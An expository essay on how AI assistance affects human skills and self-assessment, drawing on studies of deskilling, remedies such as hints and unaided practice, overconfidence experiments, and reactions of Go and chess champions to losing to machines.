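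The framework also shows that the measured benefit of AI can grow while a person gets worse both with and without it. In an example of Heydari's, a person's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their unaided score falls from 80 to 70, so the benefit grows from 10 points to 15. Testing for complementarity wouldn't reveal the decline either. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, the pair's lead over whichever scores higher alone, the person or the AI, stays at 10 points.

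Measuring people's performance without the system shows what they can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Bastani and colleagues could estimate the latter from their classes without AI, but Budzyń and colleagues had no such group.

The arrangement is "adaptive" because the best choice can change as people's abilities do. Heydari simulated a workflow with several specialised stages and too few human reviewers to cover them all. Assigning reviewers according to how people's and AI's abilities had developed worked better than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of this improvement. But Heydari assumes that the organisation can track these abilities. Few employers measure what their staff can do unaided, so most could only guess the future gain in the formula.

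### Remedies and what they cost

Giving hints before answers has the best support, since it was one feature of the tutor that prevented most of the harm in Turkey. Students spent 13% more time with that tutor than with the plain chat, and teachers had to write out the solutions and common mistakes for every problem. In a domain where the system outperforms every teacher, it would have to write this material itself, and people might not be able to check it.

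Hints can also leave too much to a beginner. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with direct advice as with prompts that only asked them to reflect, and combining the two worked best. Students who revise their work don't necessarily learn from it, but they are unlikely to learn from a hint if they do nothing with it.

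Users can also make their own attempt before they get help. The Turkish tutor required this as well, so its results can't show how much the attempt contributed. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026) with 968 participants, people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

Attempting a task in full before seeing the system's answer takes extra time. Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to read a scan alone and one minute to check the system's reading. Checking 60 scans takes an hour, but reading all of them herself first would bring the total to five hours. Reading only one scan in ten herself first would add just 24 minutes to the hour, and every patient would still benefit from the system.

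Scheduled practice without the system is a common recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues propose it for people who oversee agents, and the US aviation regulator has advised pilots to rely less on autopilot. Neither recommendation is evidence that a particular amount of practice is enough. The Polish doctors' detection rate was lower after the AI arrived, even though they worked unaided in nearly half of their examinations. If the AI caused the decline, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

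Practising without AI on real patients takes time and can also lead to missed cancers. In a Swedish mammography trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. If the same difference applied, a programme that screened 100,000 women and used standard reading for 5% of them would find about seven fewer cancers. Practising on old scans with known diagnoses avoids this risk and lets doctors check their answers immediately. An hour of this a week would take up 2.5% of a 40-hour job.

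Assistance can also fade as the learner improves, for example from worked solutions to hints and then to comments on finished work. This makes sense for training, because beginners get enough help to make progress and later do more of the work themselves. But Bastani and colleagues used the same tutors throughout, and Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI all at once, so neither study tested fading. Fading adds little time at first and more as the help shrinks. The learner also needs regular unaided tests to determine when she is ready for less help.

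### Skills people can give up

Some skills are not worth the effort of keeping. Most people who use a calculator have become slower at mental arithmetic, and schools can spend the time saved on harder mathematics. *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) describes a distinction by the mathematical biologist David Krakauer between tools that leave people less capable when the tools are taken away, such as calculators and satellite navigation, and tools that people can internalise, such as the abacus and Arabic numerals. Designers can use this distinction to identify which tools weaken a skill, but not to judge whether the loss matters.

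Bastani and colleagues argue that generative AI differs from the calculator because it affects a much broader range of skills and is often wrong. The second difference will shrink as systems improve. Fan adds that earlier machines took over simpler mental work, so schools could move on to the harder kind. But in 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, students most often delegated creating and analysing, which educators usually rank among the hardest kinds of mental work.

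A skill is safer to abandon if people without it can still tell when the tool's answer is wrong. Someone who means to calculate 412 × 19 but types 4,120 will see 78,280 on the display. She can notice the mistake without knowing long multiplication, because 400 × 20 is only 8,000. She still needs to be able to estimate, but that takes much less practice. A radiologist, however, needs the same skill to judge whether the system has missed a tumour as she does to find one herself.

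The skill is also worth keeping if the user may have to take over immediately. Someone with a broken calculator can usually borrow another, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects can't wait for a replacement.

An employer could test whether a skill is still needed by planting errors in the system's output and comparing how many are caught by people who have kept the skill and by people who have lost it or never learned it. If both groups catch the same share, the employer can stop paying for practice meant to help people check the system. The errors may be easy to see, or supervising may have taught people other ways to spot them. The system may also be so far ahead that neither group catches much, in which case the employer needs another kind of check, such as a formal proof or a laboratory test. Even if most users can give up a skill, a few may have to keep it, because somebody has to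 know which of the planted answers are wrong.

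## How people come to see themselves

People can lose a skill without realising it, or they can notice the loss and find that it changes what their work means to them. While setting up a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, Horvitz (2014) asked in *Reflections and Framing* how "our sense of who we are" would change with the rise of machines that have human-like qualities and competencies. He suggested that psychologists study this before such machines existed, using experiments that simulate them. He also asked how AI would affect people's professional aspirations.

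A person's sense of who they are includes what they believe about their own ability, what they value in their profession, and what they think makes humans distinctive. These can change separately. A Go champion who has lost to a program may judge his own strength accurately and still wonder why he should keep playing. A student who copies answers may overrate her mathematical ability without ever having thought about what makes humans distinctive. An interface could correct the student's mistake by showing her what she can do alone, but it can't settle whether Go is still worth the champion's time.

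### Mistaking access for knowledge

Even before chatbots, computers could distort people's view of their own knowledge. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher and two colleagues asked people questions such as how a zipper works. Half the participants looked up the answers on the internet, and the other half received the same answers directly. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments.

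Searching seems to have made people feel more knowledgeable in general, perhaps because they counted information they could look up as part of their own knowledge. The topics they rated were unrelated to the facts they had found, and the effect appeared even when a search turned up nothing useful, so they were probably not just mistaking those facts for things they already knew.

In the 2015 experiments, people rated how well they could explain things but weren't tested on it, so the searchers' higher ratings could in principle have been the more accurate ones. That seems unlikely, because Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices after trying to explain them.

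### Estimating a score achieved with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own performance when they use a chatbot. Participants answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT in a window beside the question. They had to consult it at least once per question, and at the end they estimated how many they had answered correctly. In a second study, some people worked without AI, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

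| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| **Actual score out of 20** | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| **Own estimate** | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| **Overestimate** | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

Aalto University's press release about this research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second study doesn't support that claim, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. AI raised people's scores and their estimates by similar amounts, so the overestimate remained. People with AI were also about as good as people without it at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

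The estimates in the table are for the person and ChatGPT together. In the first study, people also estimated how many questions they could answer alone, averaging 11.64 before the session and 11.61 afterwards. Both estimates were probably too optimistic, since an earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.45 without AI. But people were no more optimistic after spending an average of 42 minutes on the study.

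Participants also overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would have answered 17.74 questions correctly alone, but it averaged 13.65. (The spread of their estimates implies that a few people gave impossible numbers above 20, but the average was similar in groups where the spread was normal.) Much of their error about the joint score may therefore have come from overrating ChatGPT. On average, they correctly believed that they had done slightly worse than ChatGPT would have done alone.

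In many studies, the least able people overrate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their data and concluded that the effect disappears when people use AI. But in the first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its score by about 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. Chance could account for some of this difference, because some low scorers were merely unlucky. The model is meant to allow for that, but its conclusion doesn't mean that weak and strong users overestimated their scores equally.

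People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this "a very striking effect" in the press release. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so knowledge of AI accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI.

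In another experiment, people underestimated themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they predicted, and those who had used AI scored 0.53 points higher, though the difference between groups could be due to chance. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves therefore seems to depend on the task and what they have to estimate, as well as on whether they used AI.

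### How a shared result hides a person's part in it

When people work alone, they learn something about their ability by getting stuck or making mistakes. When a system helps, the result depends partly on the system, so the quality of the work stops being a guide to the person's competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls this "metacognitive decoupling".

In the example of the 100 questions, suppose the user credits herself with a fraction *c* of her improvement from 60 to 83:

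believed unaided score = 60 + *c* × (83 − 60)

If *c* is one half, she believes she would score 71.5 alone. A year later, her unaided score has fallen to 50 and the joint score has risen to 88. With the same *c*, she now believes she would score 69 alone. Her ability has fallen 10 points, but her estimate of it has fallen only 2.5.

Nobody has measured *c*, and it probably depends on the interface. In the ChatGPT experiment, users pasted in a question and read the answer in a separate window, so they could easily see who had done what. That may be why the session didn't raise their estimates of what they could do alone. A writing tool that finishes users' sentences as they type, or rewrites paragraphs they have already edited, doesn't separate their work from its own in this way.

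People are poor at remembering which parts of their work came from them and which came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them in writing, with or without AI at each step. Later they tried to remember whether each idea and each elaboration had come from them or from AI. For the elaborations, the odds of a correct answer were 65% lower when AI had supplied only the idea, and 63% lower when it had supplied only the elaboration, than when people had done both steps themselves. If someone would normally be right nine times in ten, a 65% reduction in the odds would leave her right about three times in four.

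When AI had done both steps, people remembered who did what less well than when they had worked alone, but the loss was not the sum of the losses from AI doing each step separately. This fits the idea that mixing contributions causes confusion, because it is easier to remember who did a whole item than who did which half. People also overrated their own memory, by 12% for ideas and 6% for elaborations.

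People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies in which 2,691 participants could choose whether to use AI for simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Participants used AI more than they thought they did and overestimated how much time and effort it saved. Using it once also made them more likely to use it again in the same session. A programmer who believes she only occasionally asks AI for help may be similarly mistaken, and she could check if the interface displayed a count of her requests.

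### What people value in their work

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, more than three years after he lost to AlphaGo. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player through frantic effort, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game. He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association over its fees, so AI may not have been his only reason for leaving.

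Other players responded differently to similar defeats. Fan Hui, then the European champion, lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015. He then helped DeepMind test the program and said it had changed how he saw Go. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, retired from professional play in 2019 and worked with DeepMind to test new rules, such as a ban on castling, with AlphaZero. He thought preparation with engines had taken too much of the creativity out of the opening moves.

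All three seem to have judged their own strength accurately. Lee had wanted to be the best, and a program could make that impossible. Fan and Kramnik found something else in the game to care about. Most professionals kept competing, and many improved by studying the engines. Tournaments still determine which person plays best, so players who mainly want to beat other people have lost less than those who want to find the best moves anyone can.

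Radiologists have no tournaments to keep human skill in demand, so if a system reads scans better than they do, a hospital may need fewer of them. In a 2019 survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees, mostly in Europe, 38% feared that AI would replace them, while 48% had an open and proactive attitude towards it. Those who knew little about AI were more likely to be afraid. The survey predates today's systems, and fear of losing a job isn't the same as doubting its worth, since a radiologist may feel secure in her job and still miss being the person who spots the tumour.

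In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One, who had been programming for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was central to their job satisfaction and called the change AI had brought the end of an era. Another had thought they enjoyed writing code, but found that they enjoyed what they got out of it instead. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so its employees are not typical programmers, but the two comments show why the same tool can please one person and dishearten another.

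Mathematicians disagreed about the purpose of their work even before AI could prove theorems. In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that their job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of it. On this view, mathematicians still have a great deal to do, because many of OpenAI's manuscripts are hard to follow. This is less reassuring to someone who became a mathematician for the pleasure of being the first to prove something.

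Interviews and essays like these show how people can respond, but not how common each response is. They suggest that designers shouldn't assume every user wants to keep the same part of a task. An agent that writes all the code and leaves the programmer to review it takes away the part some programmers like most.

### Deep Blue and the thinking species

Some people took Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 as a defeat for humanity. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (Van Gelder, 1997) describes two common reactions. Alarmists saw the computer as the first of many superhuman intellects. Deflationists saw an overgrown calculator whose victory meant no more than a helicopter outdoing a pole-vaulter.

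People who played down Deep Blue's win over Kasparov had two arguments. One was that Kasparov considered at most a few hundred sequences of moves and thought about them, while Deep Blue mechanically worked through billions. The other came from Descartes, who had proposed telling people from machines by whether they could hold a conversation and do many different things. Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation or do tasks other than chess, such as playing draughts.

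Van Gelder, a philosopher, replied that nobody can play good chess by mechanical search alone. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so the number of possible sequences soon exceeds what any computer can examine, even one that considers nearly a quarter of a billion moves a second. Deep Blue had to ignore most sequences, using rules of thumb that human experts had helped to supply. He concluded that Deep Blue had real intelligence, though only in a self-contained world with exact rules. It had none of the common sense people use to hold a conversation or do the shopping.

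He expected engineers to give machines common sense eventually, though it might take centuries, by working out the principles behind human common sense and building them into computers. He thought such machines would take part in ordinary human life, and people would struggle to classify them as either human or mere machines. Humanity would never lose a general contest of intelligence, because the distinction between the two sides would break down first. Humanity would instead lose "our conception of ourselves as essentially *homo sapiens*", and he saw Deep Blue as the first major step towards that.

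Machines learned to hold conversations in decades instead of centuries, so the deflationists can no longer rely on Descartes' tests. But engineers achieved this by training language models on huge amounts of text, without first working out how people think. Van Gelder expected the distinction to blur partly because machines would work on the same principles as people, so this weakens his argument. The evidence from AlphaZero is mixed. AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players, as he would have predicted, but it also uses some that grandmasters had to be taught.

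The best reply to van Gelder is that being human never depended on being good at thinking. Nearly everyone alive in 1997 would have lost to Kasparov as surely as to Deep Blue, and they didn't feel less human for it. A better chess program doesn't change the fact that people care about one another, raise children and know that they will die.

Van Gelder could answer that the best player was at least human when it was Kasparov. Philosophers had long claimed that reason gives our species a special place in the world and even a right to rule it. Deep Blue's successors threaten that claim if it means that people reason better than anything else. But the claim may just have been a poor basis for human dignity, since it would also have given clever people more dignity than others.

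### Moving the line

Deflationists illustrate what AI researchers call the "AI effect". Once a machine can do something that seemed to require intelligence, people decide that the task didn't require it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

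Hofstadter changed his mind about chess because Deep Blue disproved his prediction about what the game requires. Critics often call this moving the goalposts, but his change of mind would look more like an excuse if he had never said what would count as intelligence, or if he raised the standard every time a machine met it. Someone who accepted conversation as the test until language models passed it, and then called conversation unimportant, would have to explain what they had learned in between.

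Psychologists have also used the name "AI effect" for a change in how people see themselves. Santoro and Monin (2023) asked people how essential various attributes are to being human. Participants who had first read about advances in AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people consider distinctively human than participants who had not. Logic and calculation don't distinguish humans from machines in this way, because people think machines share them.

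The two effects could work together. If a machine takes over a task, people may conclude both that the task didn't need much intelligence and that something else, such as morality or personality, is what makes us human. This would explain why capable machines haven't obviously caused human self-esteem to collapse. But Santoro and Monin's participants gave their answers soon after reading a short text. Someone who has worked beside a better system for ten years might think differently, especially if machines also seem to show the attributes that people had come to see as distinctively human.

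### Designing for an accurate self-image

An interface could show who contributed what, for example by colouring the words that came from the system. This looks sensible because the results on memory show that people confuse the sources, but those results don't show that colouring would help. Counting words can also mislead, because a writer may put the AI's idea in her own words, or the AI may write up hers. In both cases, the count would show who wrote the words but not who had the idea.

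A display that counts the AI mistakes a user corrected and the right answers she changed to wrong ones would give her far better evidence about her judgement than one that shows her share of the credit, but it requires knowing the right answers. No experiment discussed here has tested whether either kind of display changes what people believe about themselves.

Asking for an unaided estimate first is easier. Before starting, the user estimates how many questions she could answer alone, and the interface later compares her estimate with her actual results. The comparison matters because participants in the ChatGPT experiment, who made such estimates beforehand but received no correction, gave almost the same estimates afterwards. This comparison requires her to do some of the work unaided. If a doctor reads 60 scans alone and gets 60% of them right, her true rate could plausibly be from about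 48% to 72%, so she would need to read a few hundred scans to detect a modest decline.

Researchers have tested some ways of improving self-assessment directly, with little success. Fernandes and colleagues promised people a bonus in their second study, but these people overestimated their scores by about as much as those in the first. The bonus was only 50 pence, however, and the two studies used different people. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking, a reward for effort, and both together. The feedback reduced how much people handed over to the AI, but none of the designs significantly changed how accurately people predicted their scores.

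Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that an AI system could ask users to explain their reasoning, to help them discover what they don't understand. Research on everyday devices makes this plausible, but it has not yet been tested with AI. Welsch suggests requiring several prompts per question, because most users rarely sent more than one. In the first study, however, participants sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers, about 2.4 per answer, so a minority must have sent many more. The researchers could compare those people's self-assessments with everyone else's before requiring anyone to send more prompts.

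Designers can also present the system as a tool, a colleague or an authority. In the first ChatGPT study, people who said they used it as a tool to check their own answers overestimated their scores by 5.5 points, those who described it as a partner by 5.1, and those who relied on it heavily by 3.8. But participants chose these roles themselves, so the differences don't show how presentation affects people's self-assessment. The groups' actual scores average 12.5, while the reported average for all participants is 13.0, which suggests an error.

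Describing a system as a "colleague" may encourage people to claim shared credit, and describing it as an "authority" may make them think too little of themselves, but these are only guesses. To find out, a researcher could give people the same system under randomly assigned descriptions for several months, regularly ask what they could do without it, and then test whether they can. The researcher should also ask which parts of the work they would still choose to do themselves, since even a perfectly accurate view of their ability wouldn't determine this.
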